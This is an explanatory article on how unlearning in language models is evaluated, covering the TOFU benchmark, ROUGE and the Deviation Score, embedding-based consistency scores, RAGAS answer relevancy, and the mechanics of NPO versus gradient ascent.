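# Do a language model's answers and refusals stay relevant to the question after unlearning? How this is measured

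## Unlearning and the kinds of answer it leaves behind

Unlearning means changing a language model, or the system around it, so that the model no longer gives out chosen information. Much of the demand comes from law. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand deletion of their personal data, for instance after withdrawing consent. It also cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles as training data. Unlearning can also target hazardous knowledge, where nobody's rights in the data are at stake but a developer may not want a public model to help with biological weapons or computer break-ins.

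The thorough remedy is to delete the unwanted documents from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models, so researchers look for ways to get close to the same result with less computation.

Two sets of examples define the task. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds what it should keep. A comparison model that learns from the retain set alone is the retained model. It never saw the forget set, so it has nothing to forget, and researchers treat its behaviour as the ideal. Ren and colleagues put this formally. Unlearning looks for the output distribution $p_u$ that lies closest to $p^*$, the distribution of a model retrained without the forget set:

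$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in P} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $P$ contains the output distributions that a given method can reach, and $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions.

This definition leaves open what the model should answer when a user asks about the forgotten content. A model that never learned that content might reply "I don't know", or it might guess. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that nobody can predict which. They distinguish untargeted unlearning, which only requires that the model not output the forgotten content, from targeted unlearning, which trains the model to give a specified reply such as "I don't know".

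Methods also differ in where they act. Some change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The simplest of these, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set so that the correct answers become less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a more stable variant. In-context unlearning leaves the weights alone and adds text to the prompt to steer the response. A filter can also replace the model's answer with a fixed refusal. Only changing the weights could remove the information itself, but Ren and colleagues review findings that even methods meant to remove it may only suppress it.

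### The TOFU benchmark

Much of the evidence on how models answer after unlearning comes from one benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. They fixed details such as birthplace, genre and the parents' occupations in advance. In a trial run without them, GPT-4 had given most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "tides" and "shadows".

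Because the authors are fictional, they don't appear in any model's original training data, and the experimenters know exactly where a model's knowledge of them comes from. They first fine-tune an existing model on all 4,000 pairs. Then they apply an unlearning method to a forget set of 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions, or 1, 5 or 10 percent of the data). The retained model, which is hard to obtain in other settings, is easy to produce here because the experimenters only have to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining pairs. They also test the unlearned model on real authors and general facts to see whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge.

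Maini and colleagues left in-context unlearning out of the TOFU benchmark. They regard it as prompt engineering that gives no real privacy to someone who wants to be forgotten. Later researchers have still run in-context methods on TOFU. The benchmark remains in use, and *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) reports results on it.

### Six answers to one question

One TOFU question reads: "Can you tell me about the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents?" In the reference answer, the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. *DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an in-context method of the same name, includes the answers Llama-2-7B-Chat gave under several methods. The table below compares two of those answers with four other responses that a model might give after unlearning. In the quotations from real outputs, the dots stand for Al-Kuwaiti's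 full name. The last column counts the words from the 14-word reference answer that appear in the response in the same order, with "Al-Kuwaiti's" as a single word.

| Kind of response | Response | Real or made up | Reference words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | "… father was a florist while his mother was a game developer." | Real output (ICUL, an in-context method) | 13 of 14 |
| Invented answer | "… father was a respected writer, and his mother was a dedicated police officer." | Real output (DRAGON) | 11 of 14 |
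| Template refusal | "I don't have that information." | Real template from TOFU's list, matched to this question for illustration | 0 of 14 |
| Contextual refusal | "I can't share what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents do for work." | Made up | 3 of 14 |
| Repeated question | "You are asking about the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents." | Made up | 3 of 14 |
| Gibberish | "den den of of den running running of" | Made up | 0 of 14 |

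ICUL puts examples with wrong answers into the prompt, but here it failed, and the model still gave the true answer. DRAGON's answer is deliberately wrong on both counts, because the system gives the model a fabricated biography to draw on. When the question was about the genre in which Al-Kuwaiti writes, however, the same system refused on the ground that this was personal information.

A template refusal is a fixed sentence that does not vary with the question. Maini and colleagues wrote about a hundred, including "I'm drawing a blank on that one." In a contextual refusal, the model names what it is declining to answer. The example in the table is made up, but Wang and colleagues print real ones for a different invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Asked about the profession of Hsiao's father, one Qwen model under DRAGON apologised and said it could not give out personal information, including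 the father's profession. Three other Qwen models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, returned an empty string to the same question.

The gibberish is also invented, but it closely resembles real output. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), Peng, Afshar and colleagues asked a model how Al-Kuwaiti works his native Kuwait into his books. After one unlearning method, the reply was little more than the syllable "den" over and over. *RA²* (October 2026) found that two methods based on gradient ascent still gave degenerate outputs (empty, extremely short or highly repetitive) throughout a test of free generation.

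A single response can combine more than one kind of answer. Another method in the comparison by Wang and colleagues instructs the model to answer questions about certain names incorrectly. One response gave an invented answer in its first sentence, saying that the father was a fisherman and the mother a podiatrist, and then drifted into a long, irrelevant story about a girl called Lily in a town called Maplewood.

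These outcomes affect users very differently. The invented answer reads well but misleads. Yuan and colleagues worry that people will believe such answers and spread them, and that the person who asked to be forgotten will then have to come forward with the facts. The template refusal is reasonably honest, but it leaves the user unsure whether the system understood the question.

### ROUGE and the Deviation Score

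The usual way to check for forgetting is to compare the response with the reference answer word by word. The standard tool is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) to grade automatic summaries against summaries by humans. It comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words in common. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. TOFU uses the recall form of ROUGE-L:

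$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of the LCS}}{\text{number of words in the reference answer}}$$

The last column of the table gives this fraction, which is 13/14 (0.93) for ICUL's leak and 0 for the template refusal. After unlearning, the score should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

ROUGE does not measure meaning, so it can score an answer too low or too high. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives an example of a score that is too low: "It is freezing today" recovers only two of the five words in "The weather is cold today", a recall of 0.4, although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. DRAGON's answer about the parents scores too high. It gets both occupations wrong but still scores 11/14, or 0.79, because it puts the wrong facts into the same sentence template. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) documents both errors on another unlearning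 benchmark, including a case where unimportant words alone raise recall to 0.5.

To judge a method, one needs the forget-set score and the retain-set score together. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, which presents a method that redirects a model's internal activations towards refusal, combine the two in the Deviation Score:

$$DS = 100 \times \sqrt{\text{ROUGE}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1 - \text{ROUGE}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

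The Deviation Score is the straight-line distance from the ideal point, where overlap is 0 with forget-set answers and 1 with retain-set answers, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better. A model with an overlap of 0.3 on the forget set and 0.6 on the retain set is at a distance of √(0.3² + (1 − 0.6)²) = √0.25 = 0.5, so its Deviation Score is 50.

Shen and colleagues use ROUGE-1 in the formula. Wang and colleagues use ROUGE-L and print the formula without the square on the forget term. The missing square looks like a misprint, because their results fit the squared version. On the 1 percent forget set, DRAGON has a forget overlap of 0.21 and a Deviation Score of 21.4. Without the square, the forget term alone would bring the score to about 46.

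A model that has forgotten nothing gets a Deviation Score near 100, but so does a model that has lost everything, because it no longer answers the retain-set questions either. On the 10 percent split, Wang and colleagues report 98.8 for the original model and 98.7 after gradient ascent.

DRAGON beats the retained model, supposedly the ideal, by a wide margin. Its Deviation Scores on the three splits are between 21 and 27, while the retained model's are between 39 and 42 (lower is better). Results from Yuan and colleagues probably explain this. Their retained model rarely says that it doesn't know and instead makes things up. GPT-4o classified its output as a hallucination on 74 percent of the forget-set questions. The invented answers still have an average overlap of 0.41 with the true ones, because TOFU's questions contain the names and half the phrasing. That overlap adds about 41 points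 to the Deviation Score even if the retain set is untouched. Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 on TOFU before any fine-tuning on it. A model with a forget-set score near zero is therefore more likely to be refusing, silent or broken than simply ignorant of the answers.

### What low overlap cannot tell apart

A test that passes any response with an overlap below 0.3 would pass the gibberish, both refusals and the repeated question in the table. DRAGON's invented answer would fail, but only because of its phrasing. "One taught chemistry, the other repaired boats" is just as false, but it shares no word with the reference answer, so it would pass with an overlap of 0. Invented answers pass very often when the reference answer is short. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model unlearned with NPO was asked for the date of a fictitious contract and replied 05-09-2019 instead of 06-02-1998.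 The two dates have no overlap, and a reader can't tell that the model's date is made up.

The Deviation Score has the same problem and can penalize a method for giving relevant replies. Suppose three models all reach 0.9 on the retain set and have an overlap of 0 on the forget set, where one gives template refusals, another gives gibberish and the third invents answers in fresh words. All three would get a Deviation Score of 10. A model with the same retain score that gives contextual refusals like the one in the table, with an overlap of 3/14, or 0.21, would get about 24. The reply that a user would probably find most helpful scores worse than gibberish because it repeats the name of the person in the question. Shen and colleagues saw this with their own method, whose refusals on TOFU reuse words from the context, which worsens its Deviation Score.

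Other common tests have similar gaps. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) warns that a model can reach zero accuracy on forgotten questions by producing irrelevant characters, an undesirable outcome. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that low accuracy does not show whether the model truthfully acknowledges that it cannot answer.

TOFU tests forgetting using the probabilities a model gives to answers rather than the text it generates. For each forget-set question, it computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios follow the same distribution in the unlearned model as in the retained model. Maini and colleagues concede that a model that produces gibberish can pass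 this test. Such a model may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities, much as a model that never learned the answers does.

Their safeguard is a second metric, model utility, which collapses when a model talks nonsense everywhere. But model utility covers only the retain set, the real authors and the general facts, so it would miss a model that talks nonsense only when asked about a forgotten author.

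These tests all compare the response, or the model's probabilities, with a known answer, so none of them checks whether the response still addresses the user's question. That is what "context awareness" means here, and it needs a separate measure. Wang and colleagues propose the consistency score, which compares numerical representations of the question and the response.

The similar phrase "context-aware unlearning" already has another meaning. Peng and colleagues use it for unlearning that leaves a model able to use a forgotten fact when the prompt supplies it.

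## Comparing the question with the answer by embeddings

Computing the consistency score requires measuring how close two texts are in content, even when they share few words. Sentence embeddings are the usual tool for this. They are also used to match documents to search queries and to find duplicate texts.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network called an encoder produces the list, which has the same length for every text. For example, the popular encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers, and all-mpnet-base-v2 produces 768. The list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Developers train an encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, adjusting it until the vectors of matched texts point in similar directions and those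 of unmatched texts point in different ones.

Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

The numerator of the cosine multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose an encoder used only two numbers and represented a question as (3, 4) and a response as (4, 3). The products add up to 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Because only direction matters, every vector can be scaled to length 1 without changing the result, and the cosine is then the sum of the products.

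Encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, as Tacheny (2026) explains in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, so two unrelated texts can have a large positive cosine. How large depends on the encoder. If the vectors of unrelated texts pointed in random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, their cosines would be within a few hundredths of 0.

### The consistency score and the consistency gap

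Wang and colleagues define the consistency score as the embedding similarity between the user's question and the model's response. For a forget set of $N$ questions, the calculation goes like this:

1. Put each question $q_i$ to the unlearned model and record its response $r_i$.
2. Run both texts through an encoder $e$.
3. Take the cosine of the two vectors.
4. Average the cosines over the forget set.

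$$CS = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(e(q_i), e(r_i)\big)$$

The paper's definition mentions neither the cosine nor the average in this formula. The formula is still the natural reading, because the paper uses cosine similarity to detect forbidden questions and reports one consistency score per forget set. The paper also doesn't name the encoder, which matters more because different encoders can give very different cosines for the same pair of texts.

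Unlike ROUGE and the truth ratio, the consistency score doesn't use a reference answer, so it works even for questions that don't have one.

Wang and colleagues don't want the score to be as high as possible. They want it to be close to the score of a model unlearned with NPO-RT, which is NPO plus ordinary training on the retain set, because they regard such models as good at staying relevant. The consistency gap is the distance from that reference:

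$$\Delta = \left| CS_{\text{method}} - CS_{\text{NPO-RT}} \right|$$

They take a smaller gap to mean that the responses fit the questions better. That can only be true if the reference model's own responses fit the questions.

The absolute value also discards the sign of the difference. A gap of 0.1 may mean that the answers drift off topic, if the score is below the reference, or that they echo the user, if it is above. Averaging can hide even more. A model could copy half of the questions word for word (cosine 1) and answer the other half with a stock refusal (cosine 0.08). Its consistency score would be (1 + 0.08)/2 = 0.54, only 0.02 from the NPO-RT reference of 0.52 on the smallest TOFU forget set, even though none of its responses would be useful. A histogram of the individual cosines would reveal the problem, since every value would be near 0.08 or 1.

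### Parroting

Wang and colleagues warn that extremely high similarity "may indicate parroting rather than meaningful understanding." If the model returns the question unchanged, and the encoder processes questions and responses in the same way, both texts produce the same vector and the cosine is exactly 1. A helpful response has to add something to the question or leave something out, so in practice it will score below 1. Because a useless response can get the highest score, the target should be somewhere in the middle of the scale.

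Complete copies are probably rare. A more realistic case is a response that first repeats the question and then refuses. To estimate its score, let $u$ be the unit vector of the question and $v$ the unit vector of a stock refusal, with a cosine of $s = 0.08$ between them, about what Wang and colleagues measured for template refusals. Treat the combined response as the equal average of the two vectors, $m = (u + v)/2$. Then

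$$u \cdot m = \frac{1 + s}{2}, \qquad \|m\| = \sqrt{\frac{1 + s}{2}}, \qquad \cos(u, m) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + s}{2}} = \sqrt{0.54} \approx 0.73$$

The average of the question and refusal vectors lies halfway between them. A cosine of 0.08 is an angle of about 85 degrees, and half that angle has a cosine of 0.73. Repeating the question therefore raises a stock refusal's cosine with the question from 0.08 to 0.73 without adding any content. Even a refusal at right angles to the question would reach 0.71.

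This is a simplified model. Most encoders process a text as a whole and don't average the vectors of its parts, and where they do average over words, the longer part counts for more. But Tacheny does something similar for texts of several sentences, embedding each sentence separately and taking a weighted average in which sentences closer to the overall mean count for more. Two unit vectors are equally close to their mean, so they would get equal weights and the calculation above would be exact.

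The gap would flag this response, since 0.73 is well above 0.52. It wouldn't flag a milder version in which the refusal counts twice as much as the repeated question, because the same calculation then gives 1.16/√5.32, or 0.50, almost equal to the reference. A system could reach that score by pasting a few words from the question into a fixed sentence: "I don't have that information about the occupations of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents."

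A refusal made by filling a gap in a template may still be parroting. It counts as a contextual refusal and would probably satisfy a user, but it requires no understanding of the question. A consistency score near the reference can't show whether the refusal came from understanding or from a template.

### True answers, false answers and contextual refusals

For the question about the occupations of Al-Kuwaiti's parents, the true answer (florist and game developer), DRAGON's invented answer (writer and police officer) and a contextual refusal all contain the author's full name and mention the parents. An encoder will probably place all three fairly close to the question.

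A better encoder wouldn't solve this. The question doesn't contain the parents' occupations, so it can't be closer to the true answer than to a false one, except by accident. For the same reason, the score doesn't measure forgetting. A model that had forgotten nothing would answer every question on topic, and its consistency score might well be close to the reference. The score therefore has to be read alongside a measure of forgetting, and Wang and colleagues report it beside the Deviation Score.

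Encoders are also weak at detecting false answers when the response is compared with the reference answer, because a false statement often differs from a true one by only a word or two. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) tested the encoder GTE-large on a reference answer and its negation. Of the texts compared with the reference answer, only the language model's own conclusion was closer to it than the negation was.

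*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested whether encoders place a sentence closer to its own negation or to another sentence. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a software tool to negate the first sentence of each pair. Where the rating was 0.2 or less, the first sentence was closer to its negation in 99 percent of cases, which is unsurprising because the negation at least keeps the topic. But the negation was also closer in 52 percent of cases where the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8, which means that the two sentences said roughly the same thing. The second sentence was usually closer only among near-paraphrases, in 77 percent of cases. Even some near-paraphrases failed the test. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at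 0.96, but eight of nine encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation, and the ninth gave a tie.

A small change of wording affects the embedding of a longer text even less. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a 40-odd-word sentence about Fulbright grants that differ only by the words "very well". Their cosine is 0.96, and negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98.

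This insensitivity to negation is partly useful when measuring relevance. "I don't know what his parents do" is on topic, and an encoder that ignores the "don't" will score it as such. Scores for cautious replies such as "I'm not sure, but his father may have been a florist" are harder to predict. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that embedding research has explored hedging even less than negation.

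### Names, shared words and length

Most studies of embedding similarity compare statements with statements, but the consistency score compares a question with a statement. The closest evidence therefore comes from search, where an encoder ranks documents by their similarity to a query. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built 250 questions, such as "When was Seyhun born?", together with pairs of documents that differ in one controlled respect. They recorded which document in each pair scored higher.

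Wording strongly affected the score. A document that spelled the name exactly as the question did scored higher than one with a variant such as "Houshang Seyhoun", although both contained the answer. Repeating the name also raised the score. Adding sentences that didn't mention the name lowered it, even when the sentence with the answer was still there.

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested whether these effects outweigh the presence of an answer. In one pair of documents, the question was who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document repeated the title twice and added that the game had received mixed reviews. The other included the answer, Ubisoft, among unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. The eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher in only 1 to 20 of the 250 pairs (0.4 to 8 percent), depending on the model.

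The test is deliberately harsh, and a fairer one gave a milder result. In the fairer test, both documents opened with a sentence about the right subject, but only one of those sentences contained the answer. Models trained on real search queries scored the document with the answer higher, while Contriever, trained only on unlabelled text, tended to score it lower. So an encoder's score can reflect whether a text answers a question, but this effect is weak compared with that of a repeated name, and it depends on the encoder's training. The models in this study also score by dot products, which depend on vector length, so the direction of these effects is a better guide to the consistency score than their size.

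On TOFU, the author's name probably affects the score a lot, because nearly every question contains it. A refusal that says "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents" should score higher than one that says "this author's parents", though a reader would find them equally relevant. The penalty for unrelated sentences is more useful, because it should lower the score of responses like the one that drifted into the story about Lily.

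Text length can also affect the cosine. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and computed the average cosine between comments at each length. The comments and their topics stayed the same, but with the encoder BGE the average rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. With DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.90 to 0.97. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15.

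This seems to contradict Fayyaz and colleagues, who found that longer documents score lower, but the set-ups differ. Liu and Shu lengthened both texts in every pair, and with some encoders the vectors of long texts all drift towards a common direction. Fayyaz and colleagues kept the question short and padded only the document. The consistency score is set up like their search experiment, with a question of fixed length and a response whose length varies by method. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that a mismatch in length can affect the cosine even when the meaning is the same. With vectors averaged over the words of a text in the language model Mistral-7B, the length ratio between a sentence and its translation explained 23 percent of the variation in cosine for English and French, and 33 percent for English and German.

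Liu and Shu use a control that would suit the consistency score. They replace every comment with a random one of about the same length and compute the measure again. Whatever remains after the replacement can't be due to content. In their study, 81 percent of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal forums remained.

For unlearning, one could keep the responses and shuffle the questions. Shuffling among questions about the same author would keep the names matched to the responses and show how much of the score comes from the rest of the question. Shuffling across authors would mismatch the names too. Template refusals should score about the same after either shuffle, because they don't depend on the question.

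### What a middle value means

A consistency score can be interpreted only if one knows the encoder, or at least what unrelated texts score on the same scale. Liu and Shu found that the average cosine between random comments from their two political forums was 0.11 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.52 with BGE and 0.92 with DeBERTa. A consistency score of 0.52 would therefore point to real overlap in content with all-mpnet-base-v2, match the average for random comments with BGE, and be abnormally low with DeBERTa.

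In Wang and colleagues' table, template refusals score only 0.08 or 0.09. An encoder that gives unrelated texts high scores would hardly score a question and a short refusal that low. BGE, for example, gives 0.45 to unrelated ten-word snippets, so their encoder probably gives unrelated texts low scores, as all-mpnet-base-v2 does. If so, 0.52 is far above what chance would produce, and the scale has two usable reference points, a stock refusal at the low end and a copied question at the high end.

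Tacheny compared cosine similarities from six popular encoders with human ratings on 1,379 pairs of sentences. The encoders ranked the pairs in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86 (1 would mean identical order). But the same cosine corresponded to different human ratings depending on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 for one encoder and 0.19 for another. People rated about a quarter of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while the share of cosines at or above 0.8 ranged from 17.5 percent with all-mpnet-base-v2 to 84.5 percent with GTE-base.

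An encoder whose cosines all fall in a narrow band will make every consistency gap small, so a gap of 0.01 may be impressive with one encoder and trivial with another.

When two methods have similar gaps from the reference, the choice of encoder could also determine which gap is smaller. Tacheny's finding that encoders agree on the order of pairs suggests that they would also largely agree on which of two methods has the higher consistency score. But if the reference score lies between the two methods' scores, keeping the scores in order doesn't guarantee that the same method stays closer to the reference. Suppose the reference scores 0.52, method A 0.40 and method B 0.63. B is closer, with a gap of 0.11 against 0.12. If another encoder's scores were the squares of these, their order would stay the same, but the gaps would be 0.11 for A and 0.13 for B, so A would be closer.

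Tacheny's remedy is to calibrate each encoder by fitting an increasing function that maps its cosines to human ratings. This cut the average disagreement between two encoders on the same pair from 0.18 to less than 0.08. However, the calibration only holds for the kind of rating used to fit it. On two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, the calibrated values no longer matched the ratings, although the encoders still agreed with one another. Calibrating the consistency score would require people to rate how well responses, including refusals, address their questions.

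Similarity ratings can't replace human judgements of relevance, because a relevant answer isn't necessarily similar to the question. *A Novel Approach to Scalable and Automatic Topic-Controlled Question Generation in Education* (2025) comes closer, with human judgements of whether pairs of questions share a topic. Measures based on embeddings agreed with these judgements less well than a measure based on links to Wikipedia concepts. The test used only 30 pairs, but the suggested explanation, that embeddings may also encode whether a text is a question or a statement, is relevant to the consistency score. A good response is usually a statement, so part of its distance from the question may reflect grammar. A response that repeats the question doesn't lose any of its score this way.

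### RAGAS answer relevancy

One way around the mismatch between questions and statements is to turn the response back into a question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed this for systems that look up documents before they answer. A language model reads only the response and writes several questions that it might be answering. An encoder then compares these with the user's question, and the average cosine is the score:

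$$AR = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(e(q), e(g_i)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the user's question and $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the generated ones, three by default in the current software. The idea is that one should be able to reconstruct the question from a response that addresses it. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* documentation gives the example of a user who asks where France is and what its capital is. From the response "France is in western Europe", a model might generate "In which part of Europe is France located?" That question leaves out the capital, so the similarity falls. The consistency score includes no comparable check for whether half of the question went unanswered.

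Es and colleagues also tested their measure against human judgments. For 50 questions based on Wikipedia pages, ChatGPT wrote one normal answer and one deliberately incomplete answer, and two annotators chose the more relevant. The measure agreed with the annotators in 78 percent of cases. When ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10 instead, its scores agreed with them in 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The annotators agreed with each other in around 90 percent. This is better evidence than exists for raw similarity between question and response, but it doesn't cover refusals, because both answers in each pair were attempts to answer.

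Like the consistency score, the RAGAS measure does not account for whether the answer is true. It also depends on the encoder and on the words that the question and answer share. *SCORE* (2026) adapts the measure to questions about hazards and infrastructure. Specialist terms that appear in both question and answer can inflate relevance, so *SCORE* adds a step that masks them. On TOFU, the author's name would be the obvious term to mask.

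Refusals are a bigger problem because RAGAS multiplies the score by 0 when it classifies a response as non-committal, meaning evasive, vague or ambiguous, as in "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". *All for law and law for all* (2025), a paper on a legal question-answering system, reports that this rule is in the RAGAS code but not in the formula given by Es and colleagues or the one in the documentation. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which reimplements the same logic, sets the score to 0 if all the generated questions are flagged as non-committal.

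The rule can dominate the result. Without it, both prompts that the legal developers were comparing scored around 0.9, so they concluded that the published measure mainly reflects how often a system gives non-committal answers. That may be tolerable for a legal assistant, since a lawyer who asks about a contract wants an answer. But after unlearning, the measure would rank models in the wrong order, giving 0 to a model that declines every forget-set question and a score near the top to one that invents fluent answers.

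The score of a contextual refusal depends on whether the classifier treats it as evasive. If it does, "I can't share what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents do for work" gets the same 0 as "I don't know". If not, the model will probably generate a question about the parents' work and the score will be high. RAGAS would suit unlearning better with the rule that gives evasive answers a 0 switched off. A template refusal should still score low, because nobody could reconstruct the question from it.

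*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for conversations with such look-up systems, treats refusals differently because the wording of an "I don't know" reply may not match the context, and its metrics were not designed to measure such replies. A separate judge, over 97 percent accurate, detects them first. If the documents don't contain the answer, "I don't know" scores 1 and an attempted answer scores 0. If they do contain it, "I don't know" scores 0 and the ordinary metrics apply to all other replies. One could apply this method to unlearning by treating every forget-set question as unanswerable.

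The table shows how the three measures should score the kinds of response from the Al-Kuwaiti example. All entries except the consistency score of template refusals are predictions based on how the measures work.

| Kind of response | Consistency score | RAGAS, with its non-committal rule | MTRAG rule, forgotten questions treated as unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Middle to high | High | 0 |
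| Invented answer | Middle to high | High | 0 |
| Template refusal | Low (0.08 to 0.09) | 0 | 1 |
| Contextual refusal | Middle to high | 0 if flagged, otherwise high | 1 |
| Repeated question | Near 1 | High unless flagged | 0 |
| Gibberish | Low | Low | 0 |

The MTRAG rule would separate refusals from invented answers, which the consistency score can't do, but it gives both a bare "I don't know" and a refusal that names the subject a score of 1. Only the consistency score is likely to distinguish these two refusals reliably, mainly because the second repeats words from the question.

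## How relevant are the answers of models fine-tuned with NPO?

NPO-RT models are the reference for the consistency gap, but the evidence is mixed on whether their own answers are relevant. Some experimenters got fluent answers that address the question but state the wrong facts, while others got the word "at" repeated 128 times.

### From gradient ascent to NPO

Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, amounts to minimizing this loss:

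$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ given the question $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set $D_f$. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so this loss has no minimum at which training would stop.

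Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on answers the model is already unlikely to give. At each step, the push on the correct word's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. This works well in ordinary training, because the push fades as $p$ approaches 1. In gradient ascent, the push grows as $p$ falls, with $1 - p$ rising from 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001. All of the model's answers depend on the same weights, so the rest of its language gets worse too.

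Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse. On the smallest TOFU forget set, gradient ascent reached its best forgetting result after six updates and then got drastically worse. On a larger set, the model's utility quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the best time to stop varies from case to case without a clear pattern.

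Their remedy adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO has no preferred response and treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

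The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, which stays fixed. The ratio of the two probabilities starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely. The added 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss from going below 0, and without it the formula would reduce to gradient ascent. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon the updates shrink as the ratio falls.

The brake is easiest to see in the gradient, the direction and size of each update. NPO's gradient for an answer is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

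$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training, the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1, so NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. Suppose training then makes each word of a 20-word answer ten times less likely. The probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of $10^{20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio raised to the power $\beta$ is 0.01 and $W$ is about 0.02, so the push has almost stopped. With $\beta = 0.01$, $W$ would still be about 0.77, so NPO would push about three-quarters as hard as gradient ascent.

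Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that NPO moves away from the original model far more slowly than gradient ascent does. The distance grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps under NPO, but in proportion to that number under gradient ascent.

### What the retain set adds

Nothing in the NPO loss specifies what the model should answer instead. The loss lowers the probability of one particular answer to each question, and whether the replacement is relevant depends on what the model has kept. Experimenters therefore usually add a second term computed on the retain set $D_r$. NPO-RT uses the ordinary training loss:

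$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO-RT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The alternative, NPO-KL, discourages any change in how the model responds to retain-set questions, whereas NPO-RT teaches it the answers again. NPO-KL penalizes the difference between the unlearned and the original model's probability distributions on these questions, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

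On TOFU's 10 percent forget set, Zhang and colleagues varied the retain weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 5. Model utility rose throughout. Surprisingly, forget quality (the p-value of TOFU's truth-ratio test) also rose until the weight reached 2, and then fell. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence templates while the NPO term removes specific facts, so the model produces sentences of the right form with the wrong names.

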